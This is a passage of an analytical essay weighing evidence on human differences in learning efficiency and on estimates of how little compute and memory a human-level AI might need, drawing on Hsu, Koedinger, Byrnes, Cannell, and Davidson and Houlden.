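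Hsu believes that an undamaged version, combining genetic variants already present in the population, could be "as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal human".

His calculation assumes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that their small effects add up. In his example, each of 10,000 positions in the genome has a harmful version with a frequency of 10%, so an average person has 1,000 harmful versions. The standard deviation of this number, which measures how much people typically differ from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30. Someone with 900 harmful versions would be just over 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and someone with none would be 33 above.

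Hsu's own headline figure is about 100 standard deviations, because he ignores how common each version is. That is reasonable if the good and bad versions are equally common, but with the frequencies in his example, the gain is a third as large.

The figure of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found about 40 extra differences for each standard deviation between two people's scores. The statistical noise was larger than this, at 50 to 100 differences. He treats the result as a rough upper bound.

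His assumption that genetic effects add up has better support. Relatives' scores are similar roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, and livestock breeders make good predictions using the same assumption. Breeders have also pushed animals and plants far outside their original range. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content, high-oil and low-oil strains of maize differed by 32 times the original population's standard deviation, and oil content in the high-oil strain was still rising.

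### Von Neumann and Ramanujan

Hsu suggests that John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing, might have been 6 standard deviations above average, or about one person in a billion. No test could confirm that, because too few people are at that level to calibrate one, so the evidence comes from colleagues. Enrico Fermi, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, told a former student that von Neumann was as far ahead of Fermi in speed of thought as Fermi was ahead of the student. Herman Goldstine, a mathematician, once asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited it until Goldstine stopped him ten or fifteen minutes later.

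Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his advanced mathematics from a book that listed thousands of results with few proofs. He filled notebooks with several thousand results, many of them new. If he and von Neumann had ordinary human hardware, they must have used it far better than most people do.

These cases are good evidence that a human brain can reach a level that almost nobody reaches, but poor evidence of how efficiently either man learned, because nobody measured how much experience he needed. Fermi described how fast von Neumann thought and Goldstine described how much he remembered, but neither described how efficiently he learned. Accounts of memory savants have the same limitation. Von Neumann also had private tutors from childhood, and Ramanujan neglected his other subjects for mathematics and failed his college exams. Since these stories are about the most remarkable people out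 of billions, we can infer little from them about how much learners usually differ.

### Similar progress from different starting points

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence against large differences in how fast people learn. The team was looking for fast learners. They analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners, using 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The datasets covered maths, science and languages, from late primary school to college. Each course consisted of small skills, such as subtracting a larger number from a smaller one, so the team could count how often each student had practised each one.

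They measured accuracy in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This allows for the fact that accuracy is harder to improve when it is already high. On this scale, 50% accuracy is 0 and 80% is about 1.4. The model draws a straight line for each student:

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

It also adjusts for how hard each skill is and how quickly students usually learn it. After a lecture or reading, a typical student started at about 65% accuracy and gained 0.09 log odds per attempt, or about 2.5 percentage points at first. The student needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, the team's standard for mastery.

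The table compares students at the lower quartile, with a quarter of the class below them, and the upper quartile, with a quarter above.

| Measure | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Attempts to reach 80%, given that start and an average learning rate | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Initial gain per attempt | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Attempts to reach 80%, given that learning rate and an average start | 7.9 | 6.9 |

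A slow learner needed only one more attempt than a fast one, while a student who started behind needed about nine more than one who started ahead. Koedinger and colleagues checked that their model could detect large differences in learning rate by testing it on simulated students with such differences. Among real students, learning rates differed most in language courses and least in science.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found much the same among more than 15,000 users of a maths tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. Their results imply that students at the upper quartile improved about 4% to 30% faster per attempt than those at the lower quartile, depending on the topic. They caution that the model is new and that some of its estimates were surprisingly imprecise. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports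 that college chemistry students with weaker maths started lower but learned at nearly the same rate.

### Learning ability or course design?

Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model measures learning from too late a point. Students have already had a lesson before they try their first question. A student who understood the lesson at once may start at 75%, and the model treats that quick learning as earlier knowledge. Skycak, who works on a maths-learning system, describes a pupil who got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after about 400 practice problems. Students in an accelerated class he taught did about 4,000 and averaged 3.6 out of 5. However, the tenfold difference is based on one pupil, who had already spent three years talking about maths with Skycak every weekend.

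Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found a problem with how learning rates were measured. Some students practised a skill a few times and others hundreds of times. Progress usually slows with practice, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. In one dataset, 16% of practice sequences were longer than ten attempts, and these contained 80% of the answers.

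Lee and colleagues refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. In the 20 datasets they could compare, the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. A rough calculation from their typical values gives an upper-quartile learning rate about 1.8 times the lower-quartile rate. The original estimates gave a ratio of about 1.2, and Skycak had argued for 1.5 to 2.

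The courses probably hide some differences too. *The myth of the fast learner*, from Carnegie Mellon University, says that all the systems it studied "create favorable conditions for learning". They break a subject into small skills, choose what to practise and correct mistakes immediately, so the software does much of the credit assignment. A student who is unusually good at working out why an answer was wrong therefore has less chance to benefit from that skill than she would when learning alone.

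Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that people who are ahead learn faster. Koedinger and colleagues cite research on mentally rotating shapes in which adults started well ahead of children, but the two groups' learning curves matched if the adults were assumed to have had about 2,000 more chances to practise.

Laboratory tasks can reduce the effect of earlier lessons. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* reports that among 22 people who completed all 64 versions of an object-learning task, some consistently did better than others. This suggests that people do differ in how well they learn, though attention and effort could also explain the result. The course data are therefore best read as evidence that people benefit about equally from well-designed practice. They are much weaker evidence of how people would differ if they had to learn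 from a difficult book or make a discovery.

### Brain scans and "neural efficiency"

Brain scans might offer a more direct comparison. In the late 1980s Richard Haier measured how much glucose people's brains used while they solved pattern puzzles. As *Application of Electroencephalography (EEG) in Combat Sports* recounts, people who did better used less glucose in the areas of cortex that the puzzles engaged. Researchers came to call this "neural efficiency", which suggests that some brains do the same work with less computation.

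Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist, argued in 2015 that the phrase redescribes the difference in activity without explaining it. A scan may show less activity in one person than in another because they use a different strategy, because they finish each puzzle sooner and spend the remaining time idle, or because their neurons use less energy to send the same signals. A better strategy would be learned, and neurons that use less energy would be a hardware advantage, so neither would show that the person had a better learning rule.

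Later results also make the pattern less impressive. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* reports that people with higher and lower IQs had similar brain activity when the problems were equally hard for each person. On very difficult tasks, able people may even use more of the cortex than others, according to a review cited in *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence*. A mental task usually raises the brain's total energy use by less than 5%, so these differences are small compared with its baseline of 20 watts.

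### What is a standard deviation worth?

IQ scores rank people but don't measure how far apart they are in efficiency. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they learn 30% faster or twice as fast. The ranking is informative even near the top. Hsu describes a long-running study in which children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than others in the top 1%, although the number of patents doesn't measure learning speed either.

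When a trait has a natural unit, a difference of many standard deviations can be a modest multiple. The standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimetres, so a man 6 standard deviations above average is only about 24% taller than average. The maize strains ended up 32 standard deviations apart, but oil content in the high-oil strain rose only about fourfold, from roughly 5% to 20%.

To convert Hsu's figures into learning rates, we have to assume how much each standard deviation raises the rate. In the table, we extrapolate from the two estimates of the gap between quartiles, 1.2 and 1.8, to someone like von Neumann and to a person with no harmful variants. We assume that learning rate rises in step with general ability, and give each rate as a multiple of the average.

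| Gap between quartiles | Effect of each standard deviation | 6 above average | 33 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Adds the same amount | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 times | Multiplies by the same factor | 2.3 | 86 |
| 1.8 times | Adds the same amount | 3.5 | 15 |
| 1.8 times | Multiplies by the same factor | 14 | 1.8 million |

The results range from about 2 to 14 for von Neumann and from about 5 to nearly 2 million for Hsu's ideal person. The second range is so wide that even if Hsu's extrapolation is right about the genetics, we still wouldn't know how much better that person would learn.

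### Side effects and extreme combinations

Variants that raise test scores may also have drawbacks. Genome-wide studies have found that common variants linked to autism tend to go with slightly higher scores. Similarly, farm hens bred to lay many eggs put so much calcium into the shells that many of them break bones. Some drawbacks would not matter to a machine, which doesn't have to be born or find food. Others might, because a learner that remembers details very well could be worse at seeing what they have in common, whatever its hardware. This objection is weaker for removing rare mutations that simply break something.

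Effects that add up within the normal range may also stop adding up outside it. Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence. The same arithmetic would therefore make a man without height-reducing variants 33 standard deviations of 7 centimetres each taller than average, or about 4 metres tall. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, if many variants each made synapses change a little faster, combining them all might cause new memories to overwrite old ones.

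In Hsu's example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 harmful genetic variants. Data from living people can show the effect of having a few dozen fewer, but not the effect of having none. The maize experiment shows that breeding can push a trait far beyond its original range, but storing more oil doesn't require a plant to coordinate billions of cells in a new way, as improving a brain might.

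### How large a factor?

In a well-designed course, students at the upper quartile probably learn from practice 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as those at the lower quartile. The best learners might be 2 to 14 times as fast as the average, which is consistent with Skycak's pupil. These differences therefore support headroom of up to about ten times a typical brain's data efficiency. Roughly the same factor applies to compute efficiency, because a person who needs a tenth of the practice also uses about a tenth as many brain operations. Some of that factor must come from priors, motivation and hardware, so the share due to a better learning rule is smaller.

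People may differ more in how far they can get than in how fast they learn. Many people could probably never have matched Ramanujan's work, however long they studied. Such a difference in limits can't be expressed as a ratio of data or computation.

Even if people differ only modestly in how well they learn, much better learning algorithms could exist. If every human brain inherited the same ancient learning rule, people differ mainly in the rule's settings, their experience and the harm from their mutations. Comparing people can suggest how much improving the settings would help, but a machine with a different rule could fall far outside the human range.

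## Estimates of how little compute a human-level mind needs

Several AI researchers have guessed how little hardware a human-level mind could run on if people understood intelligence well enough. Their guesses range from a single chip made in 1982 to about a hundred modern graphics cards. A different kind of estimate is how much more than a person a machine could learn with the same amount of computation as a human lifetime.

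### A 1982 chip and a 1995 home computer

Yudkowsky gives the lowest guesses. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how far people could get on existing hardware by improving only the algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at full speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human progress levelled off at running AGI on a 1995 home computer, after something like a hundred or a thousand years.

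A 286 did one or two million simple operations per second, and a 1995 home computer did perhaps a hundred million. By Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain does roughly a billion times as much computation per second as the 286 and ten million times as much as the home computer. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either guess.

One objection to the 286 is that it could not process video fast enough. Suppose the machine has to catch a ball using small greyscale pictures of 320 by 240 pixels. A simple filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. A fast 286 would need about 1.1 seconds to filter each picture, and a ball thrown across a room lands in less time than that.

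Engineers who had to work with slow chips found ways around this. A program can check one pixel in 16 until it finds the ball, which takes about 0.07 seconds, and then process only a small window around it. People do something similar, since their vision is sharp only in the centre. So a 286 might still be able to catch a ball, but the objection does show that the task would use most of the chip's time.

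Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that this is too little to hold the knowledge a mind needs to do what people do in a complicated world. A program can sometimes recompute facts instead of storing them, but he thinks the chip is too slow for that. The 1995 computer is less constrained, because its hard disk might have held a gigabyte.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues from the history of video games that software cannot make up for old hardware to this extent. Programmers learned to get nearly the full performance out of each new generation of machines within a few years. He thinks no engineer, however clever, is likely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari console from the 1970s.

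Chess programmers in 1994 had clearly not found everything that their hardware could do. In 1997 IBM used a machine with 480 specialised chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020 a writer on the forum LessWrong estimated that a modern chess program would have played at about Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994, which had thousands of times less computing power than IBM's machine. But a chess program needs to know almost nothing about the world, so it is a poor guide to how much memory a mind needs.

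Christiano has also used chess to argue that brains can be wasteful. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a brain much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person. In a rough check, Byrnes found that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would be far better at them than people are. A crow has about 1.5 billion neurons, roughly a fiftieth of the human number, so this guess is far less extreme than Yudkowsky's.

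### Byrnes's case for one gaming PC

In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC could run a human-level mind at human speed. He had in mind a PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming graphics card. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end PC from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he meant able to do original science as well as von Neumann, and he allowed researchers about three years to make the algorithm more efficient once they knew how to build it.

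His upper limit is 1e14 FLOP/s, his low estimate of the brain's own computation. An RTX 4090 falls slightly short of that at 8.3e13 FLOP/s, but he expects an algorithm written directly for silicon to need much less than his limit.

When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its invention. This was 3,000 times his limit, even though the Metaculus question set a lower bar for what counts as human-level. He suspects that the forecasters assumed AI would reach human level by scaling up existing methods, without important new ideas. If so, the two figures are compatible, since an inefficient method could pass a test of human-level ability long before anyone found an efficient one.

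### How much an adult has stored

A graphics card also has to hold the mind's knowledge in memory, or fetch it quickly enough from elsewhere. Byrnes estimated the size of that knowledge from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that its 175 billion weights would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that they held about 100 times as much information as any person has about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of that kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. The areas that store it make up perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so he put the whole cortex at about 10 gigabytes.

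The weakest step is the guess that GPT-3 knew 100 times as much as a person. Byrnes also checks the 10-gigabyte total by calculating that someone would reach it by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate he thinks is, if anything, too high. He answers the objection that people also store a great deal about sights, sounds and movements by arguing that AI models already handle each of these at least decently, and he believes each such model would compress to less than a gigabyte.

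Psychologists have reached lower figures. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the limit on erasing bits) calculated from memory experiments that people retain roughly two bits per second of what they study, whether words, pictures or music. He estimated that this adds up to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that knowing English takes only about 1.5 megabytes, nearly all of it for the meanings of words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that people handle only about 10 bits per second when they type, play games or memorise. At that rate, a person who never slept or forgot anything would store about 1 gigabyte in 25 years.

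| Basis for the estimate | Amount stored |
|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi, for English alone | 1.5 megabytes |
| Thomas Landauer, for a lifetime | 125 megabytes |
| 10 bits per second for 25 years | 1 gigabyte |
| Byrnes in 2023 | 10 gigabytes |
| Byrnes in 2024 | up to 100 gigabytes |

The low figures cover what people can report or act on deliberately. The eyes send the brain about a million times as much data as Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, and the visual system may store some things it learns from this data that the person can never describe. Even so, 10 gigabytes has room for about 80 times Landauer's figure.

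Byrnes loosened his estimate from 10 to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed out the evidence from memory savants. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that storing the books, with each word as a reference to a word list, would take about 3 gigabytes, and perhaps substantially more, since Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. But ordinary English is predictable enough to compress to about one bit per letter, so 9,000 books could take less than a gigabyte. Unless Peek also remembered what each page looked like, his case is compatible with the original estimate.

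The difference between 10 and 100 gigabytes matters more for the gaming PC than Byrnes suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times each second. A store of 100 gigabytes would not fit, so the PC would have to keep most of it in its ordinary memory. The card can fetch only about 32 gigabytes per second from there, so reading everything once would take about three seconds.

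That might still be fast enough, because people don't search their whole memory for every thought. Byrnes imagines someone who sees nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from school. If the viewer's brain had checked the painting against everything he knew, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Most knowledge therefore seems to stay inactive until a related thought brings it to mind, and a PC could keep inactive knowledge in slower memory.

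### Cannell's reply

Cannell thinks a machine has to match the size of the brain's circuits, however little knowledge they contain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes. A high-end data-centre GPU had about 100 gigabytes of memory when he wrote, so a hundred of them could store that much. According to Byrnes, Cannell estimates that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than FLOP. That number could come from allowing one byte for each of 1e14 synapses, since 1,000 such GPUs hold about 100 terabytes.

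Memory speed leads to a similar result. A GPU keeps its weights in memory chips separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. When it processes many examples together, it can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. A single mind thinking one thought at a time can reuse weights much less. A commenter on Byrnes's post calculated that 1e14 synaptic operations per second would require fetching about 1e14 bytes per second, and that an RTX 4090 can fetch 1e12. Running the mind would therefore take about a hundred cards.

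The same commenter objected that the card's 8.3e13 FLOP/s is the wrong figure to compare with the brain. A GPU runs fastest when multiplying large, full grids of numbers, but most possible connections between neurons do not exist, and most neurons are not firing at any moment. If the GPU filled the gaps with zeros and updated every neuron a hundred times a second, it would need 1e17 FLOP/s to do what the brain does with 1e14 operations.

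These are good reasons to think one card could not run a copy of the brain's network, but Byrnes does not propose copying it. He thinks many synapses exist because the brain stores and uses information in the same place, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. A computer could store the fact once and fetch it for each calculation.

Cannell replies that compressing knowledge makes it slower to use. In one example from the discussion, a neural network stores a three-dimensional scene in little space, but a computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large table of points takes far more space but gives the answer in a few steps. If the brain works like the table, shrinking its contents to 10 gigabytes could raise the computation needed well above 1e14 FLOP/s.

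Byrnes tested Cannell's argument by comparing GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language and concepts. If these areas do a tenth of the brain's 1e14 FLOP/s, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3e12 FLOP. He estimated that one step of GPT-3, including calculating how to change its weights, takes 3e11 FLOP. GPT-3, the compact network, would then need a tenth as much compute, the opposite of what the argument implies.

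His figure for GPT-3 looks too low. The usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token gives about 1e12. That reduces the advantage to threefold, and a lower estimate of the brain's activity eliminates it. GPT-3 was also far less capable than a person, so a step of GPT-3 and a human thought may not be equivalent. The comparison is some evidence that compact storage doesn't have to be prohibitively slow, but it can't show that a complete mind would fit on one card.

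The memory problem is also smaller for a data centre than for a home computer. A company running a hundred copies of the same mind could fetch each weight from memory once and use it for every copy, as companies already do when a language model serves many users. This would not work if the copies learned separately, because each would then need its own set of weights.

### How much computation to train one?

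Byrnes's figures also imply that training would take very little compute. Twenty years at 1e14 FLOP/s comes to about 6e22 FLOP, which a thousand RTX 4090s could do in nine days at full speed. This assumes that software could split one mind's twenty years of learning across the cards, and that the experience was available in recorded or simulated form.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes bases much of his forecast on the claim that a human-level mind needs "frighteningly little" training compute. He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and he takes the human cortex as proof that it exists. He expects the first AI built on this core to appear suddenly and to be far more compute-efficient than language models.

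Cannell estimates that training a human-level system on GPUs would take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, about 16 to 1,600 times as much. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that a design several orders of magnitude better would have to lie in an isolated part of the design space that evolution and AI researchers have both missed, and that each year of smooth progress makes it less likely that such a part exists.

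That last argument is reasonable, but a few more years of research add only a little evidence. Most AI researchers spent those years improving the same family of networks, so they learned less about very different designs than the amount of research might suggest. Byrnes's argument also has a gap. The cortex shows that a powerful learner can exist in living tissue, but its algorithm suits neurons, which store and process information in the same place. On GPUs, it might lose much of its efficiency to the memory limits that Cannell describes.

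### Four to ten orders of magnitude above the brain

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much better than the brain AI could learn. They listed seven possible improvements, gave a range for each, and multiplied the ranges together. The table groups these factors by whether they concern the learner's data, its algorithm, or teamwork between copies.

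| Source of improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Data: enough experience for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Data: more of it relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data: better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Algorithm: freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Algorithm: extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
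| Algorithm: fundamental improvements | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,000 to 90 trillion | 4 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden considered 14 orders of magnitude "extremely high" and worried that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. They also added 2 to 6 orders for AI to first catch up with human learning, for a total of 6 to 16.

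They don't say which gains overlap, but some pairs clearly could. A learning rule that sends errors through the whole network could count as either freedom from the brain's physical constraints or a fundamental improvement. Lowering the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude is sensible even if no gains overlap, because multiplying all the highest values gives a result that would almost never occur. If the seven factors were independent, and every order of magnitude within each range were equally likely, the product would fall between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude nine times out of ten.

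The three factors for the algorithm, which cover how good the brain's learning rule and architecture are, multiply to between 27 and 30,000, or 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The evidence for this part of the estimate is thin. Davidson and Houlden support the factor for differences between people with a rough calculation in which doubling the brain's lifetime computation adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would take about ten times as much. For physical constraints, they mention slow signals, the lack of weight sharing and synapses that respond only to local activity, but they have no measurement of their effect. They also point out that the first hardware to run human-level AI will have other constraints, such as slow access to memory.

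The three data factors multiply to between 90 and 300,000,000, or about 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude, so most of the possible gain does not depend on a better learning rule. For the relevance factor, Davidson and Houlden reason that an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day learning things that matter for the job, while an AI could do so all day. But the expert could not have skipped early childhood, when people learn how objects and other people behave, and sleep may help to consolidate memories.

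Better teaching material helps people learn, but the suggested gain of 3 to 300 times is hard to check. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that one-to-one human tutoring raised students' results by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for education but not obviously even a threefold gain in learning speed. An AI that wrote its own textbooks might do better than human tutors, or it might run out of ways to make a hard subject easier.

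Coordination accounts for the remaining factor of 3 to 10. People have to put their thoughts into words, while copies of an AI could exchange their internal activity directly. This would make a team more capable without making any member a more efficient learner.

### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest factor, which accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty in the calculation with independent factors, comes from the idea that people die long before their brains have learned all they could. According to Byrnes, Carl Shulman has made this argument on a podcast. The argument relies on a 2022 DeepMind study in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Every token passes through all of a network's weights, so a network too big for its data wastes operations. About 20 tokens per weight gave the best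 results, and the team used this ratio to train a model called Chinchilla.

Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 1e14 synapses as its weights. They assume the brain takes in one data point per second for 30 years, or 1e9 in total. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network of that size should be trained on 2e15 data points, which would take about 60 million years to collect at one per second.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens:

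error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first number is the unavoidable error, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With the brain's figures, the size term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from too little data. A network with about 250 million weights and 8.4 billion data points would have the same error, and training it would take about 47,000 times fewer operations, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. This is close to the 4.5 that Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the paper.

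The formula can't apply to brains as it stands. It implies that a language model with 250 million weights could match a person, but models of that size have trouble staying on one subject for a page. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6e23 FLOP. A human life uses about the same amount of compute, counted the same way. If the formula applied to brains, Chinchilla would therefore be as capable as a human brain that made the best possible use of its compute, but it was much worse than people at reasoning.

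Defenders of the argument could say that brains learn more from each data point than language models do, and that only the trade-off between size and experience applies to both. That is plausible, since a bigger network generally needs more data to make full use of its size. But the gain then depends on numbers that nobody has measured for brains.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a weight and a data point. The brain takes in far more than one piece of information per second, and if it stores only 10 to 100 gigabytes, it may behave like a network with far fewer than 1e14 weights. The table applies the Chinchilla formula to some alternative counts.

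| Weights | Data points in 30 years | Compute saved by the best balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 1e9 (one per second) | 47,000 times |
| 1e14 | 1e11 (100 per second) | 1,200 times |
| 1e11 | 1e9 | 66 times |
| 1e11 | 1e11 | 4 times |

Byrnes is sceptical, partly because he does not think the brain's memory is big enough to need so much experience. He also notes that people's skills tend to level off with practice, whereas a badly undertrained network should keep improving. Under the formula, going from 30 to 60 years of experience would cut the data-related error by another 18%. Older people know more words but don't generally get better at solving new kinds of problem, though ageing makes this hard to interpret. He also sees little reason to expect the cortex to follow a formula fitted to transformers, because he thinks the two learn very differently.

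Even if the argument is right, the saving in compute requires more data. The small network in the first row needs 8.4 billion data points, or about 265 years of human experience at one data point per second. A machine can easily get that much text or simulated play, but not that many results from real chemistry experiments. A machine could also make the same saving by using exactly the brain's learning rule in a smaller network, so the saving is no evidence that a better rule exists.

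### More capability or less computation?

Subtracting Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude from the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime is probably not a good way to estimate how little compute a machine would need to learn as much as a person. At the top of the range, this would leave 1e14 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can perform in about one second. That is only about a million operations for each of a twelve-year-old's 100 million words, with nothing left for seeing or moving.

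Davidson and Houlden's range describes how much more capable a learner could become with the same training compute as a person, not how little compute a human-level learner would need. They think the savings at a fixed level of ability could be much smaller, because no one could train a human-level system with as few operations as GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. Any learner has to do some work on each piece of its data.

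They compare this range with recent progress. The effective compute used for the best AI models, which counts both extra operations and better software, has grown about tenfold a year, so learning that was 4 to 10 orders of magnitude better would be worth 4 to 10 extra years of progress at that pace, if extra effective compute keeps bringing similar gains. They say the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork", and the gains would be much larger than any on record. The fastest improvement they cite is in the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which fell a hundredfold in three years.
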